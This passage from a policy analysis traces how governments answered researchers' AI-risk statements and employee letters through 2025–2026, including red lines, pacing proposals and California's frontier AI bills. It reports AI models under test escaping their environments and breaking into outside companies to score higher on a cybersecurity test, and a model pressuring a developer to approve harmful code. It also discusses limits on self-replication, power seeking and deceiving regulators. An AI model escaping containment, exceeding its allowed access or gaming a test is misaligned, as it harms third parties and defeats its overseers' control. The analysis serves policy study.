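The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced much more precise requests. The scientists met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. According to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award in 2000, signed the statements from the first three meetings, and Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice.

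IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the text from the Beijing meeting in March of that year, names five limits:

- **Replication and improvement.** An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- **Power seeking.** It must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
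- **Weapons.** It must not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** It must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- **Deception.** It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

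Most of these limits apply to what a system can do, whether or not it has done it. A regulator could enforce them by testing models before release, but a model could cross a line without harming anyone. The limit on power seeking applies to actions instead, and the word "unduly" leaves a regulator to decide how much power is too much. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is close to what the limit on cyberattacks describes, though people could dispute whether the damage was serious enough.

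The scientists wanted governments to start registering models and training runs above a certain size immediately, though they set no overall deadline. Countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules before their companies could sell AI abroad. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, and companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice that September, the scientists asked developers to give this proof to national authorities and referred back to the Beijing red lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for emergency preparedness and for research on independent verification.

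Ministers met in Seoul about ten weeks after the Beijing statement. Their text raises the same concerns about deception and replication, and includes the plan for risk thresholds. Companies at the summit promised to set out the points at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The campaign website *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes this pledge.

The company pledge more likely drew on the companies' own safety frameworks than on the scientists' list, although the timing fits the list too. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks with capability thresholds in 2023, and a year before the Beijing meeting OpenAI had reported testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself. The pledge is far more like those frameworks than the scientists' list. It lets each company choose its own thresholds and go past them if the company judges that it has reduced the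 risk enough, whereas the scientists wanted governments to enforce the same limits for everyone. The Seoul summit did not adopt the scientists' red lines, though their dialogues may have helped make replication and deception respectable subjects for ministers.

China did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul. The closest thing to Chinese uptake of the scientists' warnings is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. It lists the risk that AI could one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Two of those items are on the Beijing list from six months earlier. However, such fears were common in the safety literature by then, and Chinese official principles had called for "controllable" AI since 2019. The scientists could plausibly have supplied some of the detail, but they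 did not introduce the general concern.

Chinese diplomats have spoken about limits on AI only in general terms. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said that AI must remain under human control and that states should prevent weapons that operate without human intervention. He also spoke at length about access to technology and other countries' barriers to it. He mentioned neither the dialogues nor their limits on replication, power seeking and deception.

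In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. This is close to the Beijing statement's warning about "catastrophic or even existential risks" and its limit on self-improvement. But the essay appeared after a summer in which AI models had escaped their test environments, and scientists and officials in many countries were by then saying similar things, so the shared theme alone does not show that the essay draws on the dialogues. The essay also sets no rules, so at most it shows that the party's leadership is willing to have the danger discussed openly.

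### A deadline at the end of 2026

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, two nonprofits, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN. They asked governments to agree on international limits and have them in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. At the launch, the news site Transformer warned in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* that the signatories faced "an uphill battle turning words into action".

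The list of supporters grew from more than 200 people at the launch to more than 300, along with more than 90 organisations. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Yao and the AI company Z.ai signed from China. Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, two of the European legislators who had answered the pause letter, also signed. The best-known politicians on the list, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, have left office, and the organisers' account lists no government that has endorsed the call.

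The campaign's organisers deliberately endorsed no particular red lines and left the choice to scientists and diplomats, but they gave ten examples. Six concern how people use AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or having it pose as a human. The other four concern what AI systems can do, such as replicating themselves or resisting an immediate shutdown. In an interview with CIVICUS Lens, *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, the campaign argued that such limits would prevent catastrophic misuse without hindering ordinary innovation.

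Two days after the launch, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council about the call. Later in the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* contrasts this position with calls for international oversight. Kratsios did not name the call, but his speech counts as an open rejection of it because he refused what its organisers want, a treaty overseen by an independent body.

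According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he justified the refusal by arguing that broad overregulation stifles innovation, encourages centralisation and makes AI more likely to serve tyranny. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. The administration has since repeated its refusal, including in New Delhi in February 2026, as AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), and at the UN that September.

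*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the United States was alone in pushing back that week, but speakers from Britain, South Korea and Panama did not mention the red lines call. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Council that superintelligence was on the horizon and that the only way forward was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wanted common global norms but thought it unrealistic to try to reverse technological progress "like the Luddites". Panama's foreign minister came closer to the call by asking for an international regulatory framework.

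Several speakers did ask for specific bans, almost all of them military. António Guterres repeated his demand for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal weapons that operate without human control. Pakistan's defence minister wanted to prohibit AI applications that lack meaningful human control. Both ideas are among the organisers' examples, but diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for years before the call. The best-known limit that the United States and China share also predates the call. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

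The organisers published a series of steps that governments could take during 2026, and these make it possible to check progress.

| Step the organisers suggested | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS groups | France made AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency and issued a voluntary text for companies |
| The India summit in February endorses a first set | The New Delhi declaration concentrated on access, growth and skills |
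| The UN dialogue in Geneva in July produces a list | In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building AI capacity first |
| By the end of the year, a UN resolution invites negotiations, or ministers launch them | Leaders of more than 20 countries agreed to "explore" an international institution |

The last suggestion is much weaker than the call itself. The signatories asked for working limits with enforcement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' plan would only have started negotiations by then. The organisers probably knew that a treaty in 15 months was unrealistic. Still, this leaves two versions of the deadline, and a government that agreed to begin talks in December could claim to have met one of them.

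The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), led by Norway and Finland, is the closest to a positive answer from governments. Von der Leyen and leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, signed it that September. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) gave the number of countries as 26. The United States and China did not sign, which The Hague Insider, in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), considered a reason to doubt that global rules would follow.

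These leaders wanted mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, shared reporting of serious incidents, and perhaps an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This institution would fall short of a red line, because a company could still build a system with the dangerous ability and governments would meet only afterward. The leaders mentioned warnings from "leading scientists and executives", but they put the recent security incidents first and did not name the red lines call. The incidents probably explain most of the timing.

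The organisers seem to have narrowed their request. A year after the launch, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to limit only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. That is close to the first of the five Beijing limits.

President Macron followed on 9 November with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised to have ways to shut their systems down. That promise overlaps with one of the organisers' ten examples, a ban on systems that nobody can switch off immediately. CeSIA nevertheless complained that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement, which is fair if the standard is an enforceable agreement between states.

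Less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, no agreement of the kind the signatories requested exists. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, a target date almost a year after that deadline. Singapore's proposal to open negotiations on a framework convention suggests that it does not expect an agreement by the end of this year either.

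### A ban with two conditions

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is the most demanding of the four requests and one of the shortest. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It has no deadline and does not specify who should impose the ban.

More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter, and the organisers' count has since reached 134,015. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. The Center called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. In a poll the Future of Life Institute released at the same time, about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence,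 at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

Neither condition has an obvious test. Surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement about catastrophic risk, so if "broad consensus" meant 90 percent of the field, a small minority could keep the ban in place for decades, whereas under a simple majority the ban might end while four in ten researchers still expected disaster. Public buy-in has the same problem, and it is also unclear which public would count, since a majority in the United States would not show what people in India want. The signatories may have left these details open so that more people could sign, but a government would have to settle them before it could write a law.

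Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also objected soon after publication that the statement did not explain how to implement a moratorium or deal with the difficulty of doing so. Other critics made the same point. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details afterwards.

Nobody has yet published a search of official records for replies to this statement from the United States, Britain, the EU and Canada, so its place on the uptake scale is uncertain for all four. Their broader positions are clearer, and none of them supports a ban. The Trump administration had dismissed existential risk a month before the statement was published. In 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law. Lammy proposed resilience as the response to superintelligence.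 Von der Leyen and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, both signed the leaders' call of September 2026, which would make frontier AI development safer and more transparent without prohibiting any of it.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, has since supplied some of the missing detail. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), his response to that UN week, he asked every country to license AI companies and make them guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are safe. He also wanted criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and a rule that shuts companies out of a country's market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. A single country could adopt most of this without waiting for a treaty. Licensing is familiar, which makes it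 harder to dismiss as impractical, but guaranteeing that a future system will be controllable may be impossible with current science, so a strict licensing law could amount to a ban.

### Why refusal was so common

Doubt about the science only partly explains why governments declined. It clearly matters in Washington, and the European legislators' use of the word "alarmist" suggests some doubt in Brussels too. But other officials accepted the danger and still did not ask for a ban or a pause. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, agreed in the Security Council debate that AI was an existential threat as well as a great opportunity. She asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General, AI-related risks on the Council's agenda, and recognition that international law must guide decisions about AI. Russia's representative said that an AI race without matching efforts on safety could endanger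 humanity's future, but questioned whether the Security Council should discuss AI in general at all. If these officials meant what they said, better evidence of the risk alone would not have changed their position.

Rivalry between states is a more convincing explanation for why governments declined. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, compared AI with nuclear weapons and called for new international mechanisms, but he also said that "malign actors are racing ahead" and that countries like his must invest in AI for defence. President Lee spoke of competing for national interest while cooperating for humankind. Leaders who think this way can support norms that apply to everyone, but they will not stop developing AI before their rivals do.

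Governments also have reason to worry about cheating. If the United States and China agreed not to train models that can improve themselves without human approval, each side would have to trust the other or inspect its computers. Satellites can find a missile silo, but a forbidden training run may look from outside like any other work in a data centre. Bengio told the Council that states need verification technology because they may not trust each other, and that researchers are developing software and hardware methods. Until those methods work, a government can refuse an agreement on AI without denying that one would be good.

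The organisers of the red lines call answer that states agreed to limit nuclear and biological weapons at the height of the Cold War. That is true, but the biological case is less reassuring than they suggest, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The organisers also point to treaties that smaller states concluded without the great powers, such as the ban on landmines. A landmine treaty reduces the number of mines even if only some countries join, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies that build frontier models. Its members could still use access to their markets as leverage, as the Beijing scientists and Aguirre both propose.

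Most governments have no frontier AI company to protect, but many may still be wary of a pause because they fear being left behind. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people and about 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent did not want to miss this revolution as it had missed the industrial one. According to Brookings, a US think tank, consultations before the UN dialogue in July 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

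A ban on self-replicating AI would not stop a hospital in Algiers from using AI to read scans, so the two aims are compatible in principle. A general pause is harder to reconcile with wider access to AI, because it could preserve the lead of the countries that already have the best models. Yejin Choi of Stanford University, who briefed the Security Council right after Bengio that day, had a different priority from his. She asked for smaller models and shared public infrastructure so that more countries could build AI themselves.

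Vague wording seems to have been a minor obstacle. Critics outside government complained about it, but officials rarely gave it as a reason for declining. The extinction statement was vaguer than any of these four requests and got a far warmer reception. The Beijing limits were the clearest of the four, and no government adopted them either. Vagueness becomes a problem mainly when a request would also require large concessions, because a government cannot tell how much it would be giving up.

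Supporters of these letters often reply that the letters are meant to change the debate rather than win the exact measure they request. Struckman and Kupiec found in interviews that many signatories of the pause letter saw it that way. By that standard the letter did fairly well, because the people writing Europe's AI law answered it within weeks and agreed that the subject needed more political attention. But almost any official remark about AI risk can count as a change in the debate, and the security incidents of 2026 would have prompted many such remarks without any letters. The defence is also harder to make for the red lines campaign, whose organisers asked for a specific agreement by a date they chose.

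## Letters from AI staff and scientists after containment failures in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test broke into computer systems outside their test environments. More than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* a week after the first disclosure, and 420 scientists published a letter on AI and cybersecurity in October. Governments took several steps that autumn, mostly to deal with the security problems the incidents had exposed. The employees, however, wanted a way to slow AI development if necessary, and no government had provided one by early December. The scientists asked for better security, but officials had already proposed much of what their letter requested.

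### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, and had already reported it to law enforcement.

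Similar disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude models had accessed three companies during tests. Nichols includes this among the later cases given as background to the October letter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described two more. Meta had told a model to attack an invented company inside a test, and the model broke into a real company with the same name. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had tried to pressure an outside software developer into approving harmful code, but the developer did not approve it.

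People who agreed on these facts disagreed about the remedy. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* predicted that security good enough to contain AI models would probably take years to build, so escapes might well continue unless developers deliberately slowed down. Yann LeCun saw the incidents mainly as engineering failures that called for better engineering. A government could therefore take the incidents seriously and still see no reason to slow AI development.

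### A request for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI staff published on 28 July, did not mention any of the incidents. It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Its only request, which would not require anyone to slow down yet, was that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

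The reasoning behind the request is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each will keep going unless it can check that the others have slowed too. Nolan reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

The letter's request was older than the incidents. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the letter as building on Anthropic's call for a verifiable way to pause. Anthropic made that call on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and reported at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. The break-in at Hugging Face may still have made more employees willing to sign.

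The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August. According to a count by Andrew Trask, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and Google DeepMind. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Nobody knows how many of the other employees considered signing. Zvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate.

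OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Meta's chief scientist signed it the same day that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Zvi noted that SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was conspicuously absent.

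The wording helped attract signatures. The employees wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause, and of "emerging risks" without saying which ones. Zvi considers this ambiguity deliberate and worthwhile, because people could sign whether they feared more break-ins or human extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, objected to the ambiguity. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity.

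In 2025, Dean Ball objected that the organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence did not explain how a moratorium would work. He later signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an OpenAI employee and wrote that it would be "negligent" not to have a plan for slowing down.

### Washington's response

The Trump administration was already controlling the release of frontier models before the employees wrote to it, so its willingness to hold models back did not come from their letter. Axios traces this role to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. In the two months before the letter, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model, according to Nolan. The employees acknowledged this and asked the government to build on "work already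 underway to monitor frontier model releases".

The White House had also heard the idea directly from the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. If the administration had then adopted the request, it would have been very hard to tell whether the signatures or the private conversations had persuaded it.

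Five state legislators came closest to adopting the employees' language. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They opened with the recent incidents and did not name the letter. They addressed the companies instead of the federal government because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

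These five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, wanted the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let outsiders verify it, whereas the employees had asked only for tools that somebody might use later. The legislators spoke for themselves and did not commit their states to anything.

The argument reached President Trump after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. Coxon, whose name is on akrolsmir's copy of the letter's signatory list, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Musk publicly agreed.

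When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces", which he did not identify. Stanciuc, in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026), took this to mean the people asking for a slowdown. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

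The administration raised the same objections that critics had made to the employees in July. Trump argued that slowing down would help China. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the company heads that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of companies "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their requests to a Trojan horse.

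The employees reply to Sacks that no company can realistically stop alone. One signatory from OpenAI also raised the problem that a joint agreement to slow down could break competition law. But Altman said on 13 September that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting to give the public more confidence in its safety. This suggests that companies could do at least some of the work themselves, which makes Sacks's objection harder to answer.

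The July letter asked for tools to use later, not for the slowdown in AI development that Trump was refusing. In these accounts, no administration official addressed the request for tools. Members of Congress also talked mostly about the company heads. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited them when he called for action to slow development, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, wanted to bring industry leaders together for "one big meeting". One congressman, Ted Lieu, did connect the letter to a proposed bill on an AI kill switch, according to The Next Web.

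That meeting, or something close to it, took place at the White House on 29 September. It produced the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, according to Reuters. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, fix problems promptly and work with outside auditors, who would check, among other things, that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump also promised a board to oversee safety but did not say who would sit on it.

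Trump called the companies' voluntary safety commitment "morally binding", but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for a company that breaks it. The companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. In a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 30 July, AI experts had asked the administration to investigate the Hugging Face incident with support from independent auditors. The accord includes auditors but no government investigation.

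Trump signed an executive order on the same day, but it only told federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead it. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility.

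The task force could still recommend something like the tools the employees wanted, though its instructions have a different emphasis. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), co-chair Scott Kupor said Trump had ordered the group not to hold up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path forward. Kupor also argued that fixed rules might quickly become obsolete.

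Curi also describes a divided group. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged some oversight, including voluntary Commerce Department reviews of new models, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that regulation or a slowdown would reduce competition.

In September, TechSpot reported on a proposal for the United States and China to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents.

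| Date (2026) | US action | Compared with the July request |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 September | Trump rejects a slowdown | Refuses a stronger demand and leaves the request for tools unanswered |
| September | Dialogue and incident channel with China | International, but about incidents and not the pace of development |
| 29 September | Voluntary accord with six companies | Outside audits might help to verify a slowdown, but the accord does not provide for one |
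| 29 September | Executive order on terminology | No match |
| 4 October | Task force | Undecided until it reports |

### What the leaders' call borrowed

The international leaders' call of 21 September is better evidence that officials had read the employees' letter. The leaders did not name any letter, but after describing the recent incidents they wrote that "leading scientists and executives are warning" that development could move too fast for people to manage the risks.

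The leaders' next sentence is very close to one in *Pacing the Frontier*. The employees' sentence began "To realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large" and suggested that all three might have to buy time. The leaders wrote, "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now." Both texts then mention addressing risks and strengthening oversight. Each phrase is ordinary, but with so many in common, someone who worked on the leaders' text had probably read the employees' letter.

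The leaders left out the part about buying time, which was the reason for the employees' sentence. Their three requests overlap more with what other researchers had wanted.

| Leaders' request | Related requests by researchers |
|---|---|
| Companies adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access | Days earlier, more than 100 experts asked for independent oversight of AI companies |
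| Governments coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise | The Singapore Consensus suggested sharing incident records |
| UN members explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states at capability thresholds | The red lines call wanted enforced international limits, and *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools for slowing development |

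*Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported the experts' letter on 18 September. Three days is very little time for a letter to influence a text that 22 leaders and ministers had to approve, so the overlap on independent evaluation probably has an older source.

The proposed institution is the closest any group of governments came to meeting the employees' request. A body that can verify what companies are doing, and convene states when models reach a certain level, would help organise a slowdown. But the leaders only wanted UN members to "explore" it, and the employees had addressed the United States, which did not sign.

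The President of Finland published the call with 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The counts may differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, or because another country had joined, since the call remained open for endorsement. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the list.

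### Scientists asked for what officials had begun to propose

The scientists' letter of 13 October responded directly to the incidents. Its signatories wanted organisations to start by disconnecting from the internet any model capable of cyberattacks. This is safe but limits what the model can do and what testers can learn about it. An international body would therefore set standards for methods that allow more access, and what a model was permitted to do would depend on how well people could predict its behaviour. The body would also keep a registry of containment failures, which would eventually become public.

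*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* says the body's founders should consult governments but does not specify which government should create it, so no particular government had to answer. According to Reuters, the scientists also argued that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough, an implicit criticism of the White House accord.

Most of these ideas had already been proposed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, an Anthropic spokesperson had called in August for "stronger, shared standards" for test environments. The leaders' September call included common standards, incident reporting and a possible institution. By 30 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international board that would regulate even the release of models.

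In Canada, Solomon had already made his proposal, so the letter could only strengthen his case. It might otherwise have had more effect there, since nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian and a national news agency reported their warning (Karadeglija, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*).

Two other official positions came just before the letter. The EU's Henna Virkkunen called the AI Act sufficient on 9 October, four days before the letter, so she could not have been rejecting the scientists' proposal. On 11 October the Trump administration stopped blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. This made independent testing easier, but the scientists had not yet published their request.

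The scientists also demanded that dangerous models be disconnected by default and that incident reports be made public, neither of which is in the leaders' call. If a government adopted either measure after 13 October and cited the letter, that would be much better evidence of influence than another proposal for an international body.

Later proposals do not pass that test. Singapore proposed an incident-reporting pilot 15 days after the letter, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had already endorsed shared reporting when he signed the leaders' call. President Macron's Paris Call in November relied on companies' voluntary promises, which the scientists considered inadequate.

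On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks resemble what the scientists wanted. But Burnham had said in September, before the scientists' letter, that he hoped to broker a global agreement during the presidency.

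Burnham's reasons are closer to those of the company employees. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. That danger was the main subject of *Pacing the Frontier*, and the summer's break-ins alone would not have suggested it. But Anthropic had raised it in June and many others had discussed it for years, so he may not have got it from the letter. The compact's four subjects do not include a way to slow development.

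### How much the incidents alone could explain

The incidents could explain almost all of the timing of governments' responses and most of the measures they took. After models had broken into several companies, governments had an obvious reason to discuss testing, audits and incident reports even if no researcher had signed anything. The White House accord is the clearest example, because it refers to models that hack other systems but has no provision on the speed of development. It probably would have had one if the July letter had been its main cause.

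Besides the letters and the incidents, any of several other developments could have made the White House want an agreement quickly. AI was an issue in the midterm elections, Coxon's resignation had attracted attention, and the heads of the leading companies had publicly asked for a slowdown 17 days before the accord. OpenAI had also paused training of its most powerful models after another escape, as TechSpot reported that month.

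The administration's strongest interventions of the year, its restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, came before either letter. It imposed them after learning what such systems could do to computer security, and no petition had asked it to. In mid-September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before major incidents occurred. The summer's break-ins were evidently serious enough to produce a voluntary accord and a task force, but not a federal law.

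The letters probably had more influence on how officials described the problem. The incidents do not explain why state legislators wrote about pacing the frontier, or why a sentence in the leaders' call is so similar to one from the employees. Researchers may also have affected how officials interpreted the break-ins. Without years of warnings about loss of control, more governments might have agreed with LeCun that these were ordinary engineering failures. That influence would have come from the whole series of statements and the researchers' other work, and the dates of the two 2026 letters cannot show how large it was.

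## Requests that reached bills and laws

Legislators often record a measure's origins in its opening findings or in committee papers. Researchers' statements appear in these records mostly for measures without legal force. California's legislature endorsed one statement in a resolution, and a US senator quoted two in a bill that has not passed. In California's binding law on frontier AI, legislators instead credited a group of experts that the governor had convened.

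### An endorsement without duties

In January 2017 researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. More than 3,800 researchers and other experts eventually signed them, including Bengio, Russell and Demis Hassabis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

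The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all 23 principles and supports them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. Its only instruction is that a clerk send copies to its author, Assemblyman Kevin Kiley. On the uptake scale, the resolution counts as a quotation in an official text.

Under Principle 21, people must plan for catastrophic or existential risks and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. California's legislators had therefore endorsed something close to the extinction statement almost five years before it appeared. Another principle would put AI systems that improve or copy themselves under "strict safety and control measures", a demand made again in Congress in 2026.

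Members of the Assembly tried to renew the endorsement on 13 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the new resolution "virtually identical" to the old one. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0. It went to a Senate committee on 23 August, and Plural's *ACR 96* (2023) lists no later action. The same day, California completed a different resolution, the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), which supports the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Legislators may have preferred an official text to one by researchers, but uncontroversial resolutions also lapse because nobody gets round to them.

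### How California's frontier AI law took shape

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 22-word extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill through its campaigning arm. This connects the statement to the bill more closely than any quotation does, but through the organisation rather than the statement's wording.

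In August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that the bill, SB 1047, was the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The following month, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Both letters supported a bill that had already been introduced, so they could not have inspired it. Other prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, opposed the bill.

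Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He did not dismiss the danger, writing that there must be severe consequences for bad actors. But he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the veto message quoted in an analysis for the California State Assembly. He wanted evidence about where the technology was heading, whereas the letters had offered the judgement of eminent people.

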